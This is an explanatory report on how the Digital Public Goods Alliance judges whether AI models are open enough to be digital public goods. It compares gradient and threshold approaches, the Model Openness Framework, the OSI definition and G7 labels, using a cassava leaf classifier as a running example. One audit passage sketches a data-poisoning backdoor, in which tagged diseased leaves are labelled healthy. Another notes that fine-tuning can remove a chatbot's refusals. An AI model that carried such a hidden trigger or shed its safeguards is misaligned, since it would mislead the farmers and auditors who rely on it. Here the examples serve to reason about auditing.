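# Meaningful openness for AI models: the Digital Public Goods Standard and the risk of substantial harm

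## Digital public goods, AI models and what it means to release one

A digital public good (DPG) is a piece of open software, a dataset, a collection of content or an AI system that the Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA), a UN-backed body, has found to meet its published standard. A government that needs a system for registering births, for example, should be able to take an existing one, adapt it to local law and language, and run it without asking permission. MOSIP, an open platform for national identity schemes, is one of the larger examples. The Digital Public Goods Alliance (2026) counted five live national ID systems running on it, with about 168 million registrations in total. Tonga has linked its MOSIP-based system to another DPG, the civil registration system OpenCRVS, so that recording a birth or death automatically updates the identity register.

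The term "public good" comes from economics, where it means something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that it is impractical to stop anyone from using. Street lighting is a standard example. Software almost automatically meets the first condition because another copy costs next to nothing, but it meets the second only if its owner gives up the legal right to exclude people. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University study for the Asian Development Bank, traces the phrase "digital public goods" back to at least 2017, but the term had no official definition until the UN adopted it.

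In 2018 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened a panel on digital cooperation, co-chaired by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma. The panel recommended in June 2019 that a broad alliance create a platform for sharing digital public goods. The governments of Norway and Sierra Leone, the UN children's agency UNICEF and the Indian think tank iSPIRT started the DPGA later that year. Guterres then defined digital public goods, in a footnote to the United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020), as software, data, AI models, standards and content that are open, comply with privacy law and other applicable laws, standards and best practices, and "do no harm". A shorter web version, the United Nations' *Secretary-General’s Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, adds that they should help attain the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals on poverty, health, climate and other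 issues that UN members set for 2030.

The definition has therefore included both AI models and the condition about harm from the start. The footnote gives no test for when a model counts as open, or for how much harm is too much. In the 2024 *Global Digital Compact*, UN member states repeated the definition almost unchanged and committed to developing and maintaining, by 2030, "safe and secure" open-source software, open data and open AI models that benefit society as a whole. The commitment covers both safety and openness without giving either priority.

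### The nine indicators

The DPGA needed something more usable than a footnote. It began with a pilot review of materials for teaching young children to read, which used 51 indicators in 11 categories. According to *Assessing data infrastructure* (2022), the DPGA cut these to nine for the first version of the DPG Standard, which it published in September 2020. In the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Digital Public Goods Standard* they come to this:

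1. **SDG relevance:** the product must help to advance at least one of the SDGs.
2. **Open licensing:** the owner must publish it under a licence from an approved list.
3. **Clear ownership:** public documents must show who owns it.
4. **Platform independence:** any closed part it cannot run without must have a working open substitute.
5. **Documentation:** a technical person new to the project must be able to get it running from the written instructions.
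6. **Data extraction:** users must be able to move non-personal data in or out in a non-proprietary format.
7. **Privacy and applicable laws:** the design must comply with privacy law and other laws that apply.
8. **Open standards and best practices:** the design must follow the relevant ones, and the applicant must list them.
9. **Do no harm by design:** the developers must anticipate harm and prevent it.

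A product has to meet all nine, and the DPGA reassesses it every year. The reviewers look only at the design of the core product, not at how a particular ministry installs and uses it.

The ninth indicator covers protecting personal data, handling illegal content and shielding users from harassment. These three parts address risks posed by products such as health-records systems and discussion forums. None of them fits very well when the danger is that someone could misuse the product, which is one reason the DPGA added AI-specific questions in 2025.

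### What an AI system consists of

Suppose an agricultural institute wants farmers to be able to photograph a cassava leaf and learn which disease, if any, the plant has. The institute collects 20,000 photographs, and plant pathologists label each one with a diagnosis. Its engineers choose an architecture, which is a mathematical function with a fixed layout and several million adjustable numbers called weights. If x stands for the pixels of a photograph and w for the weights, the model is f(x; w), and its output is a probability for each disease.

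At first the weights are random and the diagnoses worthless. A training program feeds in a photograph, compares the output with the pathologist's label y, computes an error ℓ, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller. Over many passes through the n photographs, it searches for the weights that minimise the average error:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

The engineers wrote f, and they wrote the program that does the minimising. Nobody wrote w. It came out of the photographs.

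*AI systems as digital public goods* (Mirón Torres, 2025), written for the DPGA's secretariat, divides an AI system into data, code and model, plus documentation. Splitting code and model into two parts each gives six components that a developer can release or withhold separately.

| Component | In the cassava example | What someone who holds it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The labelled photographs, including some that the engineers kept back for testing | See which regions and plant varieties are missing, correct wrong labels, train a different model |
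| Training code | The scripts that clean the photographs, run the training and measure accuracy | Repeat the procedure on other photographs, check what the engineers threw out |
| Architecture | The function f, without its numbers | Build an untrained model of the same design |
| Weights | The numbers w | Together with the architecture, run the trained model and adapt it |
| Inference code | The program that turns a phone picture into x and the output into a diagnosis | Put the weights to work without writing that program again |
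| Documentation | A description of the model's purpose, accuracy and known failures, and of how the institute gathered the photographs | Judge whether the model suits a given place before relying on it |

The phone app, including its camera screen and its advice to uproot the plant, is part of the AI system but not the model. This difference matters to the Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA), which set up a working group with UNICEF in 2023. The group's discussion paper, *Core Considerations for Exploring AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, shifted the focus from AI models to AI systems so as to include the data, the outputs and how people interact with them.

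Releasing a component means putting it where other people can copy it. If the institute only runs a website where farmers upload their pictures, it has not released any component. It can still see every request, replace the model overnight or switch it off. Once it publishes the weights, architecture and inference code, a ministry in another country can run the model on phones without an internet connection, and the institute may not find out. The DPGA has had this problem with ordinary software. Governments that adopt a DPG don't have to tell anyone, so the secretariat had to combine desk research with questions to product owners to find out where 18 software DPGs were in use. It found 244 deployments in 103 countries, about three quarters of them in low- and lower-middle-income countries. With a model, the institute may also not know what modified versions other people have made.

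People who have a model's finished weights can adapt it to many other uses by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of new examples. A farmers' cooperative that grows bananas could photograph a few hundred diseased leaves, start from the cassava model's weights instead of random ones, and plausibly train a usable banana model on one ordinary computer. It would not need the original 20,000 photographs. The cassava weights already detect spots, edges and discolouration, so the new training has much less to do.

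Much of a released model's practical value comes from fine-tuning, and so does much of the worry about releasing it. A developer may have trained a chatbot to refuse to help with crimes, but someone with the weights can fine-tune it to stop refusing. A leaf classifier has few if any safeguards to remove. Stinckwich and colleagues conclude more generally that a licence alone cannot credibly secure "do no harm" when systems keep changing through fine-tuning and reuse.

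### Open licences and the four freedoms

Copyright law generally forbids copying or altering a work without the owner's permission. A licence gives that permission in writing, and an open licence gives it to everyone in advance. The owner may still set conditions, typically that users credit the author or use the same terms for any modified versions they share.

The free software movement settled what the agreement should contain in the 1980s. Its main organisation, the Free Software Foundation, held that users should be free to run, study, modify and redistribute a program. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), founded in 1998, wrote its own definition with commercial use more in mind, and it approves licences that meet that definition. The DPG Standard accepts only OSI-approved licences for software. It is less strict about content, allowing some Creative Commons licences that prohibit commercial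 reuse.

In October 2024 the OSI applied the same four freedoms (use, study, modify, share) to AI systems. Exercising them on the cassava model takes different components in each case:

- **Use** takes the weights, the architecture and the inference code.
- **Study** takes more. Someone who wants to know why the model fails on highland farms can test it from outside for weeks, or open the data and see that no photograph came from above 1,000 metres.
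- **Modify** is possible to a large extent with the weights alone, by fine-tuning. Taking a batch of mislabelled photographs out of the model's history means training again from the data.
- **Share** requires little besides permission.

The OSI defines the freedom to use a system as the freedom to use it for any purpose, including purposes the developer would hate. This has been tolerable for most software. A developer who wants to forbid particular uses has to choose a licence that is not open source.

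### Where the comparison with software breaks down

An ordinary program is almost fully open once its source code is published under an open licence. The source is what the programmers wrote, it determines what the program does with a given input, and anyone who finds a fault can trace it to a line of code and change it. This is why "open source" could come to mean open in general.

With a model, the code determines much less of how the system behaves. Two teams could run the institute's training code unchanged, one on photographs from the coast and the other on photographs from the highlands, and end up with different weights and different diagnoses for the same leaf. Nobody could find the difference by reading the code, and reading the weights would not help much either, because they are millions of numbers with no comments to explain them. Stinckwich and colleagues conclude that openness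 has to extend to the weights, the evaluation data and the documentation of training.

However, developers are often not free to release the data. Many build on sources such as Google Earth, which are free to use but not necessarily openly licensed. Other datasets contain medical records, which European privacy law gives special protection. The DPGA's discussion paper also notes that openly releasing Indigenous-language recordings can let better-funded outsiders profit from a community's language. Even the cassava photographs might contain coordinates that link a diseased field to a particular farmer.

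Lack of computing power is the other obstacle, and no licence can remove it. Model weights are a public good in the economist's sense because any number of people can hold a copy, but the processors that train and run a model are not, since a processor busy with one job is unavailable for another. This hardly matters for the leaf classifier, but a user of a large language model can have every legal freedom and still lack the means to retrain it. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, makes this point in the foreword to the study by Stinckwich and colleagues, where he distinguishes what a licence permits from whom a system benefits. The Digital Public Goods Alliance (2026) reports a similar observation by Yasha Khandelwal, an Indian startup founder, who said at the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi that open-source projects lower the barriers for local developers but that large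 technology companies still gain disproportionately from open resources.

The harm also arises at a different stage. Stinckwich and colleagues locate most of it at deployment, when somebody uses a model in a particular place, rather than at release. Even if the institute documented its classifier faultlessly, an agricultural agency could use it on a variety absent from the training photographs and have farmers pull up healthy plants. The DPGA's reviewers would not see this because they assess the core design.

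The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPG Registry* listed only three AI systems among its 243 DPGs at one point in 2026. (Marwala's June 2026 foreword gives the number as zero, but the DPGA keeps the registry and is the better source.) The low count is weak evidence that the Standard suits AI badly, since the DPGA only announced in May 2025 that it was accepting AI systems under the new requirements. It may also reflect disagreement about the goal. Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026) wrote in *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs* that there is still no global consensus on what openness in AI systems means.

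A developer about to publish a model, or a reviewer assessing an application, cannot wait for that consensus. They have to decide whether the components on offer are open enough for people outside the institution that made the system to inspect, reuse and adapt it in practice. They also have to decide whether the release could do substantial harm, meaning harm severe or widespread enough to count against releasing it.

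## What openness is for, and whether it is a scale or a pass mark

In October 2023 the community of practice, a working group that the Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA) had convened with UNICEF, proposed a way to decide how open an AI system must be to count as a digital public good. The members had realised that they first needed to define "meaningful openness". In the DPGA's *Exploring a Gradient Approach to the Openness of AI System Components* (2023), they asked how a release could preserve transparency, reusability and extensibility without strictly granting the four freedoms of open source.

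To ask what openness is for is to treat the freedoms as a means to something else. The OSI does not consider a system open source if it withholds any of the four freedoms. The DPGA and UNICEF wrote that people should not assume open-source AI is an end in itself and that the focus should be on its benefits, including outside oversight and fairer adoption. They also worried that once a developer lost control of a model, people could misuse it or disable its safeguards, but they acknowledged that researchers disagree about whether closed models are safer.

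Meaningful openness is therefore enough openness for outsiders to do what people want openness for. To apply this definition, a reviewer needs a list of those purposes, because a release can be open enough for one but not another.

### Where the three attributes came from

*Open (For Business)* (Widder, West and Whittaker, 2023) had used the same three words in the same order two months earlier. The DPGA's post credits other work but not this paper, so the connection is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Open Future, a European think tank with two people in the community of practice, discussed the paper in *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* (2023) about six weeks before the post.

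Widder and colleagues used "transparency" to mean that outsiders can access and vet the source code, documentation and data. "Reusability" meant that third parties have the practical ability and legal permission to reuse code or data. "Extensibility" meant that they can build on a finished model by tuning it for their own purposes, as the banana growers did with the cassava weights.

The paper mostly warned about what openness cannot deliver in large AI systems, chiefly generative ones. The authors accepted that outsiders can examine, run and build on a very open model. But even the teams behind the most open models usually lease their computing power from a few large companies, and the cost of running a large model for many users limits how far it can be reused in practice. Open code and documentation are also a poorer guide to a model's behaviour than to an ordinary program's. The authors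 considered openness necessary but far from sufficient for a more equal AI industry. They cited Bruce Schneier and Jim Waldo's announcement of an era of democratised language models as an example of the optimism they thought mistaken.

In the later version of their paper, published in *Nature*, Widder, Whittaker and West concluded that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI. Open Future agreed in *AI and the Commons* (2024) that openness by itself would not solve the problem. The AI Now Institute, where West works, nevertheless values "meaningful openness" because it challenges the hold of a few large companies. This meaning is more demanding than the DPGA's. A developer could publish every component of a large model and still leave the industry as concentrated as before, so a body that certifies individual products can hardly test whether openness has this effect.

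### Which purpose needs which components

A release can directly help people run, audit, adapt or reproduce a model. The DPGA did not match these purposes to components one by one in 2023. The table below is a reconstruction based on the cassava example and has no official standing. It applies only where the licence permits the purpose and the user has enough computing power.

| Purpose | Indispensable | Helpful |
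|---|---|---|
| **Run** the model on new cases | Weights, architecture | Inference code, documentation |
| **Audit** it for accuracy, faults and risks | Weights, architecture, documentation, some test cases | Training code; training data (how much is in dispute) |
| **Adapt** it by fine-tuning | Weights, architecture, new examples | Training code, original data, documentation |
| **Reproduce** it from the beginning | Data, architecture, training code | Documentation; weights, to compare the result |

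A developer who publishes everything except the data has given people almost all they need to run or adapt the model. Nobody can reproduce the model without the data, but reproduction corresponds to none of the three attributes, and the community of practice gave it little weight because of the resources it takes. That is a good reason for large language models, but a university could retrain the leaf classifier in an afternoon. For large models, at least, the argument about data depends mostly on what an audit needs.

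### Whether an audit needs the training data

The Digital Public Goods Alliance claimed in the October 2023 post that reproducing a model is different from auditing it. It said that an auditor, for example one evaluating a model's safety, needs the trained weights and the architecture but not necessarily the training data. The auditor does have to understand the data, the Alliance added, but can do so without access to all of it.

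Much of this is right. An auditor with the cassava model's weights can photograph leaves in the highlands, run the model on the photographs and count the mistakes. They can alter a picture bit by bit to see which parts the diagnosis depends on. They can ask a chatbot for help with a crime, then fine-tune the model to see how easily its refusals disappear. None of these tests requires the original data, and they measure what the model does, which is what matters to the people it will affect.

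The claim is weaker when the auditor has to rely on the developer's own test results. Suppose the institute tested its model on 2,000 photographs, and half of them showed plants that also appeared in the training set. The model might get 99% of the familiar plants right and 75% of the others. The institute would report 87% in good faith, but a farmer with a new plant should expect 75%. Testing on fresh photographs would reveal the problem, but so would comparing the test set with the training set, which takes less work. For a language model trained on much of the web, fresh test questions are harder to find.

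Other faults concern the data. Mayer (2025), in a lecture on open science, gives the example of LAION-5B, an open collection of captioned image links in which researchers found links to child sexual abuse material. Nobody could have listed those links from the weights of a model trained on the collection. Weights are also not enough to settle questions about consent, copyright and whose fields the photographs show. The example also counts against careless openness, since anyone could download the links.

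A sample of the data is enough for some of these questions. If one label in ten is wrong, an auditor who checks 500 of the 20,000 cassava photographs will notice. Rare faults are different. Suppose someone has slipped in 50 pictures of diseased leaves with a blue tag in the corner, all labelled healthy, so that the model learns to pass any leaf with a blue tag. A random sample of 500 would contain none of the 50 with a probability of about

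(1 − 500/20,000)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.28

and tests on leaves without tags would show nothing wrong. If the developer picks the sample, even this calculation is too optimistic.

So the 2023 claim holds for audits of behaviour but not for some audits of origin, which need access to the whole dataset. Even those audits don't require the institute to publish the dataset, because an auditor could search all 20,000 photographs on the institute's own computers without taking a copy. The community of practice considered this kind of "hosted access" as one option. But the institute would then choose the auditors, and might not choose its harshest critics.

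### The gradient proposal of October 2023

The community of practice proposed separate minimums for data, model and code. It took the idea of degrees of openness from earlier work, including Irene Solaiman's levels of release for generative AI and Tim Berners-Lee's five-star scale for open data.

It was most permissive about data. Fully open training and testing sets were the ideal, but it also accepted two lesser forms, called "aspirational openness". A developer could offer a sample, a synthetic dataset modelled on the original, or hosted access to the whole. Alternatively, the developer could publish the data under a use-restricting licence, which permits reuse but forbids listed purposes. In every case, a data card or similar document had to describe the data's source, structure and processing.

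For the **model**, the group required the weights and the architecture. It would accept either a full open-source licence or one that restricts use, and called the second option "ethical openness". It encouraged but did not require developers to share anything else that would make fine-tuning or retraining cheaper, including their training strategies and tacit knowledge.

The group was strictest about code, requiring both training and inference code to be fully open source by the OSI's standards. The post includes no explanation, but possible reasons are that code seldom contains sensitive personal data, such as medical records, and that open-source licenses have existed for decades.

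Under these rules, the cassava institute could have qualified by releasing 500 sample photographs and a data card, the model's weights under a licence that forbade using them to set crop-insurance premiums, and the training scripts under an ordinary open-source licence. A foreign ministry could have run and adapted the model but not retrained it on the original photographs, and an insurer could not lawfully have used it to set premiums.

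The members recognised that if a sample is enough, a developer who could release everything has less reason to do so. They listed this problem among their open questions, along with which licences to accept and whether the approach would work on real applications.

Despite its name, the proposal had a pass mark. Its stated aim was to define a "necessary and sufficient minimum of openness" for a DPG. The gradient described the different ways of reaching that minimum, and a system that fell short on any of the three components would not have qualified.

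### Why the group changed course in 2024

The group sent its final recommendations to the DPG Standard Council, which maintains the Standard, in August 2024. By then it had more than 50 members, who had not agreed on everything. Gimpel reports in *Community of Practice Recommendations for Assessing AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* that the group dropped the gradient and recommended a yes-or-no test of whether a model release conforms to the OSI's new Open Source AI Definition.

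The main reason was practical, since the whole DPG Standard works this way and the DPGA's staff needed a rule they could apply. The OSI had meanwhile done most of the work of writing one. Its definition was still an early draft when the group published its gradient in 2023, but a year later the group could refer to it instead of maintaining its own minimum for each component.

These are sound administrative reasons, but they do not show that a model must be either open or not open, with nothing in between. Some members saw this and wanted a description of each component included with the verdict, using the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework (MOF), which sorts models into three classes by how many components are open.

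The recommendations remained fairly lenient on data. The OSI accepts a detailed description, which it calls data information, in place of data that a developer cannot share. The group added that developers should open as much as possible, through subsets, samples, synthetic data or instructions for gated access. Many members thought this too weak and argued that a system with closed training data is not truly open. The group became stricter on licences than it was in 2023 and rejected use restrictions, mainly because nobody could enforce them.

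### Why the 2025 Standard is stricter still

The Standard Council followed the group on the yes-or-no test but went further than the group on data. In *The Role of Open Data in AI systems as Digital Public Goods*, a post from around the beginning of November 2024, Nordhaug, who heads the DPGA's secretariat, announced that the Council would propose to keep open training data mandatory. Nordhaug argued that the features that distinguish DPGs from other open-source products, such as platform independence, depend on the data.

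Another argument was consistency, because the DPGA had just decided to recognise datasets as DPGs only if they had fully open licences. Accepting AI systems with closed data would undercut both that rule and the open data movement. Nordhaug expected fewer systems to qualify and left room for a more permissive rule later, once people understood the tools for sharing data responsibly and the DPGA had heard more from poorer countries about what they wanted.

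The Council adopted the requirement. Mirón Torres explained in May 2025 that a developer must openly license every dataset used to train, validate or test the system, and he conceded that this was a high bar. According to its 2023 discussion paper, the Digital Public Goods Alliance already required open training and testing data as an interim rule while no formal definition of open-source AI existed. The gradient proposal and the 2024 recommendations would both have relaxed that rule, but the Council accepted neither relaxation.

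The adopted DPG Standard fits awkwardly with the purpose Gimpel described. In explaining the 2024 recommendations, Gimpel wrote that the Standard is rooted in whether products are useful in practice, not in open science. The OSI's definition fits that aim reasonably well, and Gimpel placed it around the MOF's middle class, Open Tooling. The adopted Standard corresponds to the top class, Open Science, which is the one that makes reproduction possible. A ministry that only wants to run and adapt a model doesn't need that much openness. The case for the stricter requirement therefore has to rest on auditing, on independence from the original developer, or on the hope that a demanding label will lead to more data being released.

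The Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA) had some reason to fear a looser label. In a post on open data, it complained that people often call systems "open-source AI" when their developers have released the weights but disclosed nothing about the training data.

### The United Nations University study

Stinckwich and colleagues argued in a June 2026 study that openness should be treated as a matter of degree. They hoped to influence a review of the DPGA's AI rules planned for that year. Their research began with a workshop for 25 experts at UN headquarters in June 2025. They then interviewed 21 people (though their list of interviewees has only 20 entries) from governments, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society. Most interviews lasted between half an hour and an hour. In January and February 2026 they surveyed 37 experts recruited through targeted emails and LinkedIn.

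Survey respondents rated how important ten attributes are for an AI system to be a digital public good, on a scale from 1 to 5. Five of the average ratings are relevant to openness and harm. The sizes of the two subgroups can be calculated from the published figures.

| Attribute | All (37) | Developed countries (15) | Developing countries (22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely accessible, without third-party interference | 4.70 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
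| Do no harm | 4.62 | 4.47 | 4.73 |
| Transparent, at least to a certain extent | 4.59 | 4.67 | 4.55 |
| Open-source, at least to a certain extent | 4.38 | 4.67 | 4.18 |
| Free of charge | 4.03 | 3.73 | 4.23 |

Respondents rated all ten attributes highly, so the differences are small. Open-source status ranked ahead only of being free of charge. Respondents from developing countries, whom the DPGA most wants to serve, rated open-source status about half a point lower than those from developed countries did. The published standard deviations give a rough 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.94 points for that gap. With ten attributes to compare and fewer than 40 respondents, a gap like this could easily be due to chance.

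The authors also found that experts who rated open-source status highly tended to give lower ratings to public benefit and the SDGs. They concluded that the push for maximum openness can conflict with safe and beneficial outcomes, but they read too much into the correlation, which describes the priorities of 37 experts and doesn't measure the effects of opening a system.

In the interviews, the authors asked whether AI systems need a separate definition from the general one for DPGs. Of the 20 interviewees whose answers they report, nine said yes, four said no, and seven preferred to extend the existing definition. Whether openness has degrees is a different question. In their summary, the authors say that stakeholders consistently treat openness as a spectrum, but in the chapter on the interviews they admit that nobody explicitly called it non-binary. They inferred it from the variety of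 answers. For some interviewees, openness meant that a tool was free to use, while others wanted to see the whole process of building it. One proposed releasing a system in stages. Another insisted that users must never have to ask a rights holder for permission, which is close to an argument for a strict yes-or-no test.

The survey also could not have settled whether openness is a scale or a pass mark, because its questions referred to systems that are open-source or transparent "at least to a certain extent", which already implies degrees.

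The authors' better arguments don't depend on the interviews or the survey. The authors cite Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), who identified 98 different concepts of openness across various fields and question whether "open or closed" adequately describes something as complex as an AI system. They also point out that an all-or-nothing rule excludes even useful systems if their makers cannot release data because of privacy law or a community's rights. They take the scarcity of recognised AI systems as another sign that the rule fits badly, though this is weak evidence so soon after its adoption.

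They therefore recommended that the DPGA use the MOF as a shared vocabulary for degrees of openness and not as a pass-or-fail measure. They also recommended a formal route to recognition, through governed access, for systems that depend on sensitive data. One example is a data trust, in which an institution manages the data on behalf of the people it concerns. Such an arrangement would have to specify its legal basis, who may have access, how communities share in the benefits, and who is responsible if someone misuses the data.

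### The DPGA's reply

Gimpel and Mirón Torres replied on 23 June 2026 that openness is a threshold, not a spectrum. They also use the MOF, but they wrote that a system either is a DPG or isn't, and that it must meet the framework's most demanding class to qualify. They argued that a more permissive rule would gradually weaken the premises on which DPGs rest.

They admitted that the high bar excludes some useful systems trained on sensitive data. They favoured building better tools for governing such data before considering whether to lower the bar. They welcomed the study as a contribution to their review of the open data clause. They also mentioned that the G7 had recently published its own account of levels of openness, so the DPGA was defending a single threshold while governments were beginning to describe several levels.

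### Describing by degree and certifying by threshold

On the general question, the two positions are compatible. Suppose a reviewer records how open each component is, on whatever scale suits it, and calls the result aᵢ for component i. The certifying body sets a minimum tᵢ for each. A system qualifies if

aᵢ ≥ tᵢ for every component i

The values aᵢ show the degree of openness, and a certificate shows whether they all reach the minimum. Both use the same evidence, just as a school report can give a pupil's marks alongside the word "passed".

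The description should stay a list, because a total score doesn't show which components are missing. Suppose a reviewer gave each of the six components up to two points and added them up. A developer who withheld only the weights would score ten out of twelve, and so would one who withheld only the data. A pass mark based on the total would treat the two alike, even though outsiders could run the second system immediately and would have to retrain the first before using it. Setting a minimum for each component avoids this. The DPGA proposed such minimums in 2023 and applies them now.

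Stinckwich and colleagues do not want to abolish certification either. They recommend requiring further evidence from applicants, and the experts at their first workshop were worried about "open washing", in which developers claim the label of a public good without real openness. Describing openness by degrees does little on its own to prevent this. A ministry browsing the registry wants to know that it can use any product listed there without negotiating, and a clear minimum gives it that assurance.

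The substantive disagreement is over the value of t for training data. Stinckwich and colleagues would accept governed access as sufficient when the data is sensitive, while the DPGA requires publication. Suppose the cassava photographs reveal which farms are diseased, and a farmers' trust lets approved researchers search them but not copy them. The system fails under the present Standard but could pass under the proposed route, and describing it more carefully would not remove that difference.

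Neither side has produced evidence that decides the point. The study shows that a small group of experts values several things besides openness. The DPGA has explained why public data is desirable, but it has not shown that governed access would defeat the purposes of a DPG, and it argued in a 2023 post that an audit does not require public data. Its stronger argument is that if a lesser form of access is enough, developers who could publish their data may stop doing so. Accepting governed access only where the developer could show a legal or ethical obstacle to publication would reduce that risk, though reviewers would have to judge whether the obstacle was real.

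In the meantime, the DPGA could publish the description alongside the verdict, as some members of its community of practice suggested in 2024. Applicants already have to document their data, code and model separately, so this would add little work. Systems that fail only on data would benefit most, because a yes-or-no answer puts them in the same category as a website that has released nothing, even though a health ministry could already run and adapt them.

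## Listing what has been released and naming how open it is

A developer can call a model "open-source" after publishing everything, including the training data, or after publishing only the weights with a list of forbidden uses. To find out which, a reviewer has to check each component and record what has been released before choosing a name for how open the model is.

### Making the inventory

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the reviewer first list everything that went into making the model, with the version, location and licence of each item. The reviewer then matches the items to a set of standard components. Several files often belong to one component.

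Completeness and openness are separate properties of a release, though people usually treat them as one. A release is complete if all the components are available, and open if their licences let anyone use, change and share them. If a developer publishes every component but forbids commercial use, the release is complete but not open. A release of only the architecture, the weights and some basic documentation, all without restrictions, is open but far from complete.

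For each component, the reviewer needs to check whether outsiders can obtain it, what its licence permits, and whether the documentation is good enough to work from. The reviewer can test availability by downloading the component from an ordinary account, because a link in a paper may be dead or lead to an application form. The reviewer also needs to read each licence, because a permissive licence on the code may not cover the other components.

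It is unclear what kind of licence suits model weights. White and colleagues argue that weights are data and therefore recommend an open-data licence, but they also accept software licences such as Apache 2.0. They describe the legal position as an untested grey area. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the Open Source Initiative takes no position on whether copyright covers weights and wants only an explicit statement that they are free for everyone to use.

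The list may also have to include more than the model. Mozilla's *Technical Readout Columbia Convening on Openness and AI*, which came out of a 2024 meeting with Columbia University, covers a model's code and data, as well as the hardware and the interfaces through which people use it. It notes that nobody can say with confidence what corresponds to source code in an AI system. The Columbia framework describes openness across these layers but has no classes or pass mark, so it is more useful for checking that an inventory is complete than for naming how open a release is. In the cassava example, it is a reminder to list the phone app, which a ministry would need as well as the model.

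Suppose the institute releases its leaf classifier as follows.

| Component | Can outsiders get it? | Licence | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | Yes | Apache 2.0 | Technical report |
| Code for processing the data and training the model | Yes | Apache 2.0 | Setup guide |
| Inference code | Yes | Apache 2.0 | Setup guide |
| 2,000 test photographs and the code for scoring them | Yes | CC BY 4.0 (photographs), Apache 2.0 (code) | Description of how the institute chose them |
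| 18,000 training photographs | No | None | Detailed description of where they come from and how pathologists labelled them |
| Reports, test results and descriptions of the model and data | Yes | CC BY 4.0 | Not applicable |

The institute owns the photographs, and the farmers have agreed to publication. The institute is withholding the photographs because it hopes to sell a seed company access to them.

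### The Model Openness Framework

White and colleagues sort the components into three classes, each of which includes everything in the class below. The lowest is Class III.

| Class | Components it adds |
|---|---|
| **III. Open Model** | Architecture; final weights; technical report; evaluation results; model card; data card; sample outputs (optional) |
| **II. Open Tooling** | Training, validation and testing code; inference code; evaluation code; evaluation data; supporting libraries and tools |
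| **I. Open Science** | Research paper; datasets; data-processing code; intermediate weights; model metadata (optional) |

A model card is a short document describing a model's intended uses, test results and risks, and a data card is the equivalent for a dataset. Intermediate weights are copies of a model's weights that the developer saved partway through training.

That makes 17 components. *The MOF in a Nutshell*, a summary by LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's AI branch, gives 16, and White and colleagues use both numbers in the same paper. The numbers probably differ because the paper's list of acceptable licences has a single entry for weights, while the classes list final and intermediate weights separately. The difference doesn't affect which class a model belongs to.

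With a Class III release, people can run the model and build on it. Class II lets them repeat the developer's tests and look for faults in the code. Only Class I gives them what they need to examine the whole process or reproduce it.

The framework grades how complete a release is, but not how open its licences are. A release with a restrictive licence on the weights gets no class, whatever else it includes. Code needs an OSI-approved licence, and documents need an open-content licence such as CC BY. For datasets, White and colleagues prefer an open licence but accept any licence, or none, so a Class I model may still fail the DPG Standard, which requires openly licensed data.

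Developers classify their own models, usually by filling in a web form called the Model Openness Tool. The Linux Foundation doesn't check the answers and relies on other people to dispute false ones. The tool produces a file for the developer to include with the release, but this file leaves out every component that the developer withheld or released under a restrictive licence. The file can't replace the inventory, because a reader couldn't tell a withheld dataset from one whose licence forbids commercial use.

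### The Open Source AI Definition

Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition, from October 2024, has a single bar. Besides the four freedoms, it requires what the OSI calls the "preferred form" for modifying it. This has three parts:

- **Weights**, and any other parameters, under terms that the OSI has approved.
- **Code** for the whole process, including the scripts that filtered the data, trained the model, tested it and run it, under an OSI-approved licence.
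- **Data information** detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. It has to cover the origin, selection, labelling and filtering of all the training data, and to list where people can get any data that is public or that third parties supply, including for a fee.

According to Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness*, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) drew on the component lists of both the Linux Foundation and Mozilla. The OSI's checklist for reviewers shows the definition spanning the three classes of the Model Openness Framework (MOF) without matching any of them. The definition requires data-processing code, which the MOF asks for only in Class I, but it does not explicitly require evaluation results or a model card, which a release needs to reach even Class III.

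How much data a developer may withhold depends on which OSI document one reads. In its answers to frequently asked questions, the OSI distinguishes four kinds:

- **Open** data, which anyone may copy and reshare. The developer must share it.
- **Public** data, which others can inspect for as long as it stays online. The developer must disclose where it is.
- **Obtainable** data, which others can get, perhaps by paying. The developer must disclose where.
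- **Unshareable** data, such as patients' records. The developer must describe it so well that a hospital could assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients.

The same document counts all legally shareable data among the things people need to modify a system. The definition itself requires only the description and the lists. The cassava institute, which could legally share its photographs but doesn't want to, may withhold them under the definition's wording but not under the OSI's explanation.

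The OSI does not certify systems. When it tested a draft of its Open Source AI Definition, volunteers found that five models met the requirements: Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed under different licences.

### The G7's four labels

The G7's *Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language* (2026) describes openness as a spectrum. The G7's digital and technology ministers approved the non-binding document in Paris on 29 May 2026. The Open Source Initiative (2026) says its staff helped write it during a three-month partnership. The ministers ask anyone who calls an AI system "open" to state at least which components are available, and they offer four labels.

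| Label | Weights and code to run the model | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open Source AI with Open Data** | Yes | Yes | All of it | Open source |
| **Open Source AI** | Yes | Yes | All of it, or data information where sharing is impossible | Open source |
| **Open Weights AI** | Yes | Not required | Not required | Open source |
| **Weights Available AI** | Yes | Not required | Not required | Restricts use, for example by purpose, country or commercial status |

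The second label is close to the OSI's definition, but its exception for withheld data is narrower. A developer may release data information in place of the data only where sharing the data is "legally or technically impossible". Commercial secrecy is not a valid reason, so the cassava institute's plan to sell access would disqualify it from the label.

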